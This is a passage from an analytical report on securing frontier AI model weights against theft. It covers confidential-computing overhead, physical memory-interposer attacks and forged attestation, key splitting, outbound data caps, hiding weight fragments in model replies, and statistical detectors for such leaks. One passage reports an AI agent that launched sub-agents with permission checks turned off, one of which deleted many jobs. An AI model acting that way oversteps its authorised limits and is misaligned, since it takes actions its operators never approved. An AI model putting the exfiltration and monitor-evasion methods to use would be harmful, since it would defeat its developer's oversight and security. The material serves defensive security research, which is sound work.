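The speed penalty used to be a good reason to avoid this approach. Earlier studies cited in *CloakLM* put it at roughly 10 to 20%. In May 2025, Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* reported that a prototype added just under 1% to response times for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs.

Asad and Grunseid made a more careful comparison on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. They ran each workload twice on the same machine with the same disks, once with the protection on and once with it off.

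| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Single chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Single chip, standard software as shipped | About 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

The calculations hardly slow down. Sending a command to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when the software sends nearly two hundred commands for each fragment of text. Bundling them into one command removes most of this delay. The rest of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between chips. Training slows down more because its chips constantly exchange updates.

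For a developer serving users from 100,000 chips, a 3% loss equals the output of 3,000 chips, and a 35% loss equals the output of 35,000. A developer with good engineers can therefore use the protection with little loss, but one that simply switches it on may conclude that the loss is too large. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the loss looks small, though they report that Nvidia found similar results. They did not measure traffic between servers, and they assumed that the protection works.

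### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Since 2025, several research groups have shown that this protection can fail when an attacker has physical access to the server. In each of the attacks below, the researchers placed a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

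| Attack | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access, a $50 device, DDR4 | On Intel, the ability to read or write protected data; on AMD, hidden backdoors in protected virtual machines |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access, DDR4 | Data protected by an Intel system called SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment, DDR5 | Intel signing keys, and a way to pass Nvidia's check with no protection running |
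| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, control of the server's software, $159 of parts, DDR5 | On Intel, a protected machine's memory and false attestations |

The Hacker News (2025) reported that a rogue provider or an insider with limited physical access could use Battering RAM to undermine attestation. WireTap is a passive attack, and Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves* (2025) describes it as invisible throughout. Both attacks worked only on older memory, so a developer could still hope that newer servers were safe.

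*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) ended that hope within weeks. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers bought theirs second-hand at a price a hobbyist could afford. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false statements about any software. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so they could run AI software without protection and still pass the check.

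De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) then showed in *DDRop* that an attacker could interfere with DDR5 memory as well as eavesdrop on it. After one short visit to install a device, they carried out the rest of the attack in software. They made their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they demonstrated two other results, reading a victim virtual machine's memory and switching that machine into a debugging mode, only under the default setting of Intel's system. The false attestation also worked under the stricter setting.

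The researchers attacked the main processor's memory, not the AI chip's, and did not steal a frontier model. But the key service releases the key based on the attestation, so an attacker who can forge an attestation receives the key, and a provider already stores the encrypted weights that the key decrypts. The attacker may not need physical access to the server that runs the model, because a signing key taken from one genuine processor can be used to sign attestations for software on another. A developer can prevent this by accepting attestations only from a list of processors that it knows to be in secure places, as Chuang and colleagues recommend.

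Intel, AMD and Arm responded that physical attacks fell outside what their products were meant to withstand, according to The Hacker News. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position for the DDR5 attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no fix. Nvidia's documentation also lists physical attack among the threats its design does not cover. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The weakness exists because Intel gave up guarantees that its earlier version had provided so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

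Some recent attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines, or forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another that lets privileged software recover data from those virtual machines. A remote intruder who had taken over the provider's software could use attacks like these. Chip makers do say they defend against this kind of attack, and they can often fix the flaws with updates. The developer's key service then has to refuse any machine that lacks the update.

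Attestation is also limited because it identifies software, not where that software is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an internet connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a different, compromised machine. The flaw affected working products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

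### When the attacker owns the building

The chip makers' position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents protected servers mainly fears hackers and other tenants, and relies on the provider's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues observe that the makers designed these protections for data centres whose operator looks after physical security. A developer that distrusts the operator needs protection that the chip makers do not promise.

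A large provider's technicians work every day with servers that an outsider would find hard to reach. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that contractors, people who tamper with equipment in transit, and authorities who compel access could also reach the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry definition in which confidential computing should make theft by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". But the attack equipment costs $159, a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model, so expense will not deter anyone who already has physical access.

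Confidential computing still makes theft harder for a single employee. An administrator could copy the weights from an ordinary server remotely. With confidential computing on and every known flaw patched, a thief has to physically open the machine, and DDRop also requires control of the server's software. In a large company, different people usually handle the hardware and the software, so a dishonest technician would probably need an accomplice. The protection is weakest against the attacker in Habryka's argument, a provider whose executives could order both employees to cooperate.

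The developer can partly fill this gap with physical checks. Installing an interposer normally requires switching off the server, which the developer would notice. The developer could then withhold the key after a restart until one of its employees had inspected the machine, or it could fit seals and cameras that the provider does not control. These checks are feasible for a few racks but much harder across 100,000 chips, or about 12,500 servers, where machines fail and restart daily.

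A developer can also use confidential computing in its own buildings to protect the weights from its administrators, and rely on its own guards to keep interposers out. The hardware then works under the conditions its makers intended.

### Newer proposals

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding when and where a model's weights may be decrypted. The standard keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The machine must request a single-use random challenge from the key service and include it in its attestation, so an attacker cannot replay an old attestation. The developer can also withdraw access later.

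The sequence is close to the one in Anthropic's paper, so the main contribution is a common format. That could be useful, because Gekker and colleagues identify the lack of shared attestation standards as an obstacle to adoption. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs the key service and the model's side in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 published tests check the code's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip.

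Even a perfect implementation would depend on the hardware beneath it. Pogorelec points out that if an attacker extracts a signing key, the key service can't distinguish signatures made with it from genuine ones. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem and refers users to the research on physical attacks. Withdrawing access can stop a machine from obtaining the key next time, but it can't erase weights that somebody has already copied out.

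*CloakLM* is designed for cases where an attacker gets hold of the raw contents of the AI chip's memory. Serving software normally lays out weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes a stolen copy easy to reassemble. CloakLM shuffles the layers and scatters their pieces around the memory, while keeping a private map so that the model still runs. It also fills the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

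In tests, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from an ordinary memory copy in about eight hours. With the pieces scattered, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They measured no slowdown in answering users, though loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. These results are encouraging for about 300 lines of code, but the models had only 8 to 30 billion parameters, and the attacker tried orderings of the pieces until one produced a known answer. Because the copy still contains all the weights in readable form, a state could take it away, spend months on it and look for a better method.

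CloakLM also relies on the server's operating system and hypervisor being trustworthy, since anyone who controls them can read the private map. It therefore can't defend against a provider that runs the hypervisor. It fits better with rented bare metal, where the developer controls the software and mainly fears somebody tapping the hardware. The paper presents it as a way to make theft harder and as a complement to confidential computing, which seems fair.

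The most ambitious idea is the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to answer a question. If it detected tampering, it could erase its secrets. Companies already protect cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, and the module would need a powerful AI processor. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked the module eighth in importance among priorities for AI security and confidential computing fourth.

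The module is the only one of these proposals meant to resist a state that physically holds the machine. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete device to be several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so either the seal would have to enclose all of them, along with their power and cooling, or several modules would have to exchange data securely. The model's answers would still leave the device, so a rival could use them for distillation.

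AMD has begun to sell chips with physical protection for other purposes. Its November 2026 announcement, carried in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, introduced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips. These are designed for edge devices, which work outside data centres, and would not run a frontier model. But they show that AMD will design against physical attack when it sees a market, and large AI developers might be able to create one.

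### When neither side will give up custody

Some customers are as unwilling to share their data as developers are to share their weights. Haslam (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks, have become vital to some big users of AI. Pogorelec writes that AI companies are being asked to hand increasingly valuable models to customers who insist on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders.

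With confidential computing, the customer's data can go to a protected area on the developer's side, or the weights can go to a protected area on the customer's side. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service of the first kind, which hides prompts and answers even from the infrastructure operator. The party that sends its data or weights takes the greater risk, because the other party controls the hardware. If the protection fails, customers' data leaks in the first arrangement, while in the second the developer loses a model that it also sells to everyone else. A developer should therefore offer the first arrangement wherever the customer will accept it.

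Customers bound by law or by an air gap may refuse. Nvidia has published a design for the second arrangement, in which the developer supplies the encrypted weights and the approved program, and the customer decides who may use the model, where the answers go and which records to keep. A separate authority releases the key. The developer and the customer need not show each other their source code, but they have to agree on the fingerprints, network connections and logging rules. The design does not protect the customer against a malicious program supplied by the developer, so the customer has to rely on its own limits on outgoing connections.

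An air gap makes it harder to release the key, because the machine can't contact a key service at the developer's headquarters. In Nvidia's design, the developer loads the key into a service on the customer's site. If the customer's administrators run that service, they can probably obtain the key, and the developer must again rely on the contract.

Physical attack is the larger weakness. A customer may have the machine to itself for years and can disconnect it from the network while attacking it. Few banks would try to steal a model, but an employee might, or a foreign intelligence service might find the bank easier to break into than a hyperscaler. Mistral's 2024 leak came from a customer's employee. In the earlier 20-site example, adding ten customer sites with an assumed yearly risk of 2% each would raise the chance of losing the weights from 9.5% to about 26%.

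Developers have nevertheless begun to place models on other organisations' premises. In April 2025 Google announced that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that customers can run in their own data centres. The offering uses Nvidia's chips and confidential computing. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Outsiders can tell little from these announcements about how well the weights are protected.

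A weapons laboratory has armed guards, cleared staff and long experience of keeping secrets from foreign states, so it may protect weights better than the developer could, but the developer has to accept that the government holds a working copy. Commercial customers vary far more, and the developer has to rely mainly on the hardware, whose makers do not claim to protect against the attack that a customer is best placed to carry out. Until tamper-resistant AI hardware exists, a developer would be wise to inspect each site before sending anything, and to send commercial customers only models whose theft it could tolerate.

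## Setting the number of copies, the keys and the limits on outgoing data

Hardware protection can fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine. A developer therefore also has to limit how many readable copies of the weights exist, who holds the keys to the encrypted copies, and how much data each site can send out in a given time.

### Backup copies

Another backup of customer records mostly helps, which is why the 3-2-1 rule calls for three copies. Each readable copy of model weights also protects against loss, but it gives a thief another chance to steal the whole model. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance per year of being destroyed and a 0.5% chance of being stolen.

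| Readable copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 5 | Practically zero | 2.5% |

The second copy lowers the risk of loss by almost one percentage point and raises the risk of theft by half a point. The third raises the risk of theft by another half point but lowers the risk of loss by only a hundredth of a point. A developer that considered theft and loss equally bad would stop at two readable copies, and one that considered theft more than twice as bad as loss would keep only one.

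Encrypted copies are different, because a thief also needs the key. Whether a copy can stay encrypted depends on what it is for.

Inference copies have to stay readable while they serve users. They offer some protection against losing the weights, but developers often serve models at reduced precision, and a reduced-precision copy is a poor starting point for further training.

Training checkpoints can be encrypted on disk, but the training software has to read the latest one whenever hardware fails, so it needs automatic access to the key. If a checkpoint stores each weight and two running averages at 32 bits apiece, a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes. A developer that saved one every hour for 90 days and deleted none would have 2,160 checkpoints, or about 26 petabytes. The size of a checkpoint does little to slow a thief, who can leave out the averages and round the weights to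 fewer bits, which reduces it to a terabyte or two. A checkpoint from the last week of training is also nearly as valuable as the finished model. The developer should therefore keep only a few checkpoints and encrypt each with its own key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including any forgotten on a backup drive.

An archive copy only needs to be read in an emergency, so a developer can keep three or more encrypted archives in different cities at little extra risk, as long as it keeps the key somewhere else. It should occasionally test that it can restore an archive, and do so inside a site that already holds readable weights.

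Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a way to identify which copy of a model leaked. They hid a 128-bit label in one layer of the model, enough to record where and when the developer made the copy. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after training the model further, as a thief might. They did not test whether it would survive deliberate attempts to remove it. The developer also needs the stolen file to read the label, which it is unlikely to get from a government that runs the model in secret.

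### Who holds the key

The simplest arrangement is to let the cloud provider hold the key. Its storage system then encrypts the weights and decrypts them whenever an authorised account requests them. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against a thief with the developer's cloud login, or against a provider whose managers control both the storage and the key.

A developer can instead keep the key in its own hardware security module, a sealed device that uses the key internally and erases it if someone opens the case. An intruder cannot copy the key out, but anyone with a valid login can still use it through the device, so the developer also has to restrict and log requests. The developer needs at least two devices in different places, because if rented servers get their keys only after attestation, a broken connection to a single device would stop every restarted server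 from loading the model.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to have its own secure key store that the host server cannot read. They say current chips don't meet their requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the barrier around the chip's memory depends on a protected area in the server's main processor.

The developer can also split a key among several holders, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is the height of a curve at zero, and each holder gets the height at another point. For example, if the key is 7 and the curve is 7 + 2x + 3x², the heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give five shares: 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three shares are enough to recover the key. They rise by 11 and then by 17, and on this type of curve the rise grows by the same amount at each step, in this case 6. The rise from x = 0 to x = 1 must therefore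 be 5, so the key is 12 − 5 = 7. Any three shares determine the curve, but with only two, every possible key fits some curve. Real systems use much longer numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

Suppose that any three of five shares rebuild the key and that each share has an independent 1% yearly chance of theft. There are ten ways to pick three shares from five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the chance that a thief gets at least three is

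10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985,

or about 1 in 100,000. The developer loses the key if fewer than three shares survive, which means that at least three are destroyed. If each share also has a 1% chance of destruction, the sum is the same, so the chance of losing the key is also about 1 in 100,000.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief gets the key | Yearly chance of losing the key |
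|---|---|---|
| One whole key | 1% | 1% |
| Five whole copies of the key | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five shares, any three needed | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Five shares, all five needed | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

Copying the key reduces one risk by raising the other, whereas splitting it three-of-five reduces both by a factor of about a thousand.

These figures hold only if the risks to each share are independent. If all five holders used the same type of device, and a flaw in it had a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing every share, the risk of theft would rise a hundredfold to about 1 in 1,000. A thief can also accumulate shares over time. Over ten years, each share has a 9.6% chance of being stolen, and the chance that a thief has collected three rises to about 0.75%. The developer can prevent this accumulation by issuing new shares each year from a different curve with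 the same key, because old shares do not combine with new ones. The risk over the decade is then about 1 in 10,000, the sum of the yearly risks.

Splitting the key works best for archives. Three people can meet once a year to restore a backup, but they can't approve every restart in a fleet of 12,500 servers. Combining the shares puts the whole key in one place again, so they should do this inside a hardware security module and change the key afterwards. A developer that rents should also make sure no provider holds three shares.

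### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so dividing 8 trillion by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the number of seconds a thief needs to copy a terabyte of weights.

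| Outbound limit | One terabyte | The same weights compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy out the weights within hours, before the security team has organized a response. At 10 megabits per second, the team would have more than a week to respond, unless the thief compresses the file.

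The cap on outgoing data has to be high enough to serve customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. For 100 million users, that is three terabytes a day, or about 280 megabits per second. If 20 sites shared the work, each would need about 14 megabits per second. A thief who had broken into all 20 could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have a terabyte in eight hours, so the developer has to monitor the total as well as each site. Images and sound require a much higher cap, because one image a day raises each user's traffic about 50-fold, and adding half an hour of speech raises it about 1,000-fold. Brown and colleagues suggest generating images and sound on separate machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights send out only text.

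Text also compresses very well, generally better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes using this difference to set stricter caps. In the most extreme version, the strongest model answers only very short questions from a weaker model outside the boundary, and the weaker model writes the full reply to the user. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the protected zone. They also want hardware to enforce the cap, because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off a software cap.

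The developer sometimes has to send out the weights. Delivering a new one-terabyte model from a training site to 20 other sites means sending 20 terabytes, which would take about six months at 10 megabits per second. The developer therefore needs an exception to its cap, such as a faster connection opened for each release, and a thief would try to use that exception. The SL5 draft avoids the need for an exception by requiring encrypted drives for large transfers.

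### What compression does to these times

The 16-fold figure comes from Brown and colleagues. Companies that compress a model to run it more cheaply have to keep it fast and accurate, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. The researchers sorted small groups of weights into clusters, replaced each group with a typical member of its cluster, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. They then rebuilt the models, trained them briefly and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

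| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.52 bits, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, against 1 billion for the smaller one, which may explain much of the difference. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold. They based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

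How far a model can be shrunk also depends on how many bits per weight it starts with. A trillion-parameter model fits in one terabyte only if it already uses 8 bits per weight, so shrinking it 16-fold would leave half a bit per weight, and at that level even the small model lost 8 points. At 1.15 bits per weight, the file would be 144 gigabytes and take about 32 hours to send at 10 megabits per second, instead of 14. Either way, the security team would have a day or so instead of nine days. But nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, and a model that lost 10 or 20 points might not be worth stealing.

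Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft through a public service would take. Their attacker controls the server, opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the replies. The time in days is

T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits sent to each user per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. They assume a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to one tenth. With text alone, the full model would take 6,000 days and a copy compressed 32-fold about 190. If users also receive one image a day, the times fall to about 118 days and under four days.

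Brown and colleagues also assume a constant 0.1% chance of detection per day. For text alone, that gives the thief a 0.25% chance of finishing unnoticed with the full model and an 83% chance with the compressed one. The constant rate probably overstates the thief's chances. As they acknowledge, detection should become more likely as the thief becomes more active, and compressing a huge model on the victim's own servers takes computation that somebody might notice.

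Researchers tried two ways of making the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, worked better against theft of the whole model, but the researchers could undo the rearrangement for a single layer.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can also shrink s, the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose doing this by rerunning a random sample of replies on a trusted server.

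A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, a second, trusted server should pick the same tokens. A thief who hides data in a reply has to change some of those tokens, and the trusted server can detect the changes. It can check every token of a finished reply in a single pass, which takes several times less computation than generating the reply.

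In practice, rounding differences between chips sometimes change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. A thief can hide data in these near-ties, so the method limits the leak but doesn't stop it. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they cut the hidden capacity to under 0.5%, which slows a leak at least 200-fold. With that slowdown, sending the 144-gigabyte file under the 10-megabit cap would take about nine months instead of 32 hours, and by then an openly available model may have nearly caught up.

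This result assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the logs, the trusted server or the gateway through which replies leave, and cannot predict which replies the developer will check. It also excludes physical theft and side channels, and Rinberg and colleagues mention stolen backups as a separate route. The trusted server needs its own readable copy of the weights, so the developer has one more copy to guard.

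The earlier work left open how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method rated dangerous. Within 250 replies, this rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest streams of traffic, and it never caught an attacker who did not know the seed.

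The replacement test keeps a running score that starts at 1. For each reply, it records whether a token differed from the expected one by more than a near-tie would explain. Let q be a cautious estimate of how often this happens on honest traffic, and let λ be the size of the bet, which sets how much each reply changes the score. The test multiplies the score by 1 + λ(1 − q) if it happened and by 1 − λq if it did not. On honest traffic, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's theorem the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Adding another 1 in 200 for the chance that q is too low, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The full test averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as a near-tie.

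On four open models, the test caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed and changed only near-ties were harder to catch. The test caught them reliably on two of the models at the higher leak rates, but on one of the others it caught none within 250 replies, even at 0.03 bits per token. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate q, so a developer that updates its software every week may have to recalibrate every week.

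At 0.03 bits per token, leaking even the 144-gigabyte file would take about 38 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow leaks still threaten small secrets. An intruder on an inference server might therefore send out the key and get the encrypted file elsewhere. The loading program should erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and the archives should use different keys from the inference copies.

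### Anthropic's limits and approvals

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data and approval by a second person in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. It described the limits as preliminary and experimental, and did not publish a rate. The company said that setting them had forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which had already improved its ability to detect intruders. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying out the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems.

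Second-person approval requires an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* adds that privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and that sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the login is valid. The report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", so the times in the table above would at least double for an uncompressed copy.

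Approval works only if the second person thinks about the request. The same report describes employees' reviews of commands proposed by Anthropic's coding tool. The reviews were weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. People who approve access to weights could do the same. Software can also act without any approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Nothing suggests that weights leaked, but requiring approval for employees' requests would not have stopped those agents.

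Anthropic has since moved towards stricter isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, according to its safety roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed its staff, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. It had not given physical security the same attention in those prototypes.

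Anthropic had also built a prototype that checks whether live answers come from a specific set of weights. As part of that work, it began signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes in transit, and this had already caught one rare, harmless fault. It has not said how much hidden data the prototype would let through, or whether it runs at every provider. In the same update, Anthropic added goals for physical and server security because it is using more of its own data centres and more bare metal. It aims to complete most of these and its other security improvements by July 2027.

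### Who can enforce the controls on rented machines

| Control | Who can enforce it on rented bare metal | What an attacker with physical access can do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted archives | Developer, by encrypting before upload | Take the file, but not read it |
| Key in the developer's own hardware | Developer | Try to take the key or the weights from a running server |
| Split key | Developer, if no provider holds enough shares | Take only the shares kept at that site |
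| Outbound limit | Developer on its own servers and gateway; provider on the outer network | Copy to a drive or connect another cable |
| Second-person approval | Each company, for its own staff | Skip the request altogether |
| Checking answers | Developer, if it controls the gateway, logs and trusted server | Take the weights by another route |

The limit on outgoing data is the hardest of these to enforce on rented machines. A developer can send all traffic from its servers through a gateway it administers and set the cap there. But an intruder who takes over a server may find a way around the gateway, and only the provider can block every other route out of the building, so the provider has to enforce a second cap on the outer network. One advantage over an owned site is that a dishonest administrator at the developer can't raise the outer cap without the provider's help. The outer cap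 offers little protection against the provider's own managers, who can raise the cap themselves and control the meters that would show it.

The developer can keep the logs and the trusted server that checks answers in its own building or with a different provider. This requires a fast connection for the sampled prompts and answers, but the weights don't have to cross it after the first delivery.

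None of the network controls stops someone who can open the machine from copying the weights. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second can store a terabyte in about 17 minutes, and the outbound meter would not record the transfer. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude this attacker from their calculations. A developer that fears the provider's technicians gains more from reducing the number of rented sites with readable weights than from lowering the cap on outgoing data at each one.

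## Contracts, government orders and audits

Technical limits can't fully stop a provider's own technicians from accessing the weights, so a developer that rents machines needs a contract that limits who may touch them and a way to check that the provider complies. Governments complicate both tasks because they can order a provider to do things its contract forbids, and can also give orders directly to the developer.

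### Terms a developer needs

Providers rarely publish their contracts with AI developers, but CoreWeave has filed two with the US securities regulator, with some passages removed. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers. Its rules on customer data apply to any file OpenAI stores on those servers, so they cover model weights.

| Term | Failure it guards against | What OpenAI's main agreement provides |
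|---|---|---|
| Named sites | The provider moves or copies weights to a weaker building | No clause |
| Limits on staff access | A technician or manager reads the weights | CoreWeave may not access or share the data unless the law requires it |
| Access logs | Someone gets in and nobody can tell who or when | CoreWeave must watch for suspicious activity and keep records of incidents; no clause gives OpenAI the routine logs |
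| Notice of incidents | The developer hears of a theft too late to stop it | Written notice "without undue delay"; the filing omits the deadline |
| Inspection rights | The provider's description of its security is wrong | No site visits, but OpenAI may try to break into CoreWeave's systems |
| Subcontractors | Staff of an unknown company can reach the machines | OpenAI must approve subcontractors for core work, except CoreWeave's affiliates |
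| Deletion with proof | A copy survives on an old drive or a reused server | CoreWeave must keep nothing and clear servers before passing them on; no clause requires proof |
| Exit | Service stops before the developer can move | Service continues for a transition period; the filing omits its length |

CoreWeave left the exhibit on security standards out of the filing, and order forms for particular purchases override the main agreement. The exhibit or the order forms could fill some of these gaps.

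The right to test is unusual, because customers generally can't probe a provider's infrastructure. OpenAI has to give CoreWeave the results and keep them confidential, so CoreWeave's other customers may never learn of a fault that affects them too. If OpenAI wants stricter security than the agreed standards, CoreWeave treats the request as a new feature and charges OpenAI the cost plus a margin. A developer should therefore settle its security requirements before it signs, while it can still choose another provider.

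CoreWeave must report an incident whatever its cause. Incidents include an intrusion at a subcontractor's facility connected with OpenAI's confidential information, even if nothing seems to be missing. Covering such intrusions suits weights well because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place.

OpenAI is more demanding about location with its own subcontractors. Under its *Professional Services Security Measures*, a subcontractor that wants to hold customer data on its own systems must submit a plan at least 15 days in advance, listing storage locations, transmission paths, retention periods and the deletion process. A developer could ask a cloud provider for the same kind of plan for every site that will hold weights.

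Terms can differ widely even at one provider. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave suspend service at its sole discretion to protect its network or for emergency maintenance. With OpenAI, CoreWeave may suspend service only in a few cases, such as a binding government order, an agreed outage or an unpaid bill. Meta can ask CoreWeave to delete its data when the contract ends, but CoreWeave may first keep it for a recovery period. This is useful for business records, but it leaves a full copy of any weights on machines the developer has stopped using.

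The servers' owner can also change. Under OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, either company may transfer the agreement as part of a merger or a sale of its business, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse a change of control at CoreWeave. A developer that would object to a rival owning the servers should cover that case explicitly in the contract.

Exit terms matter because the provider may end the contract. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026) on a personal blog, described agreements under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies have since changed the deal. Anthropic's October filing puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side can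 give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Ninety days is still very short notice for a company that procures capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

### Why damages cannot make good a theft

A court can order a provider to pay damages for a stolen model, but it can't retrieve every copy. To win damages, the developer would have to discover the theft and prove that the copy came from that provider's machines, which is hard if twenty sites hold the same file.

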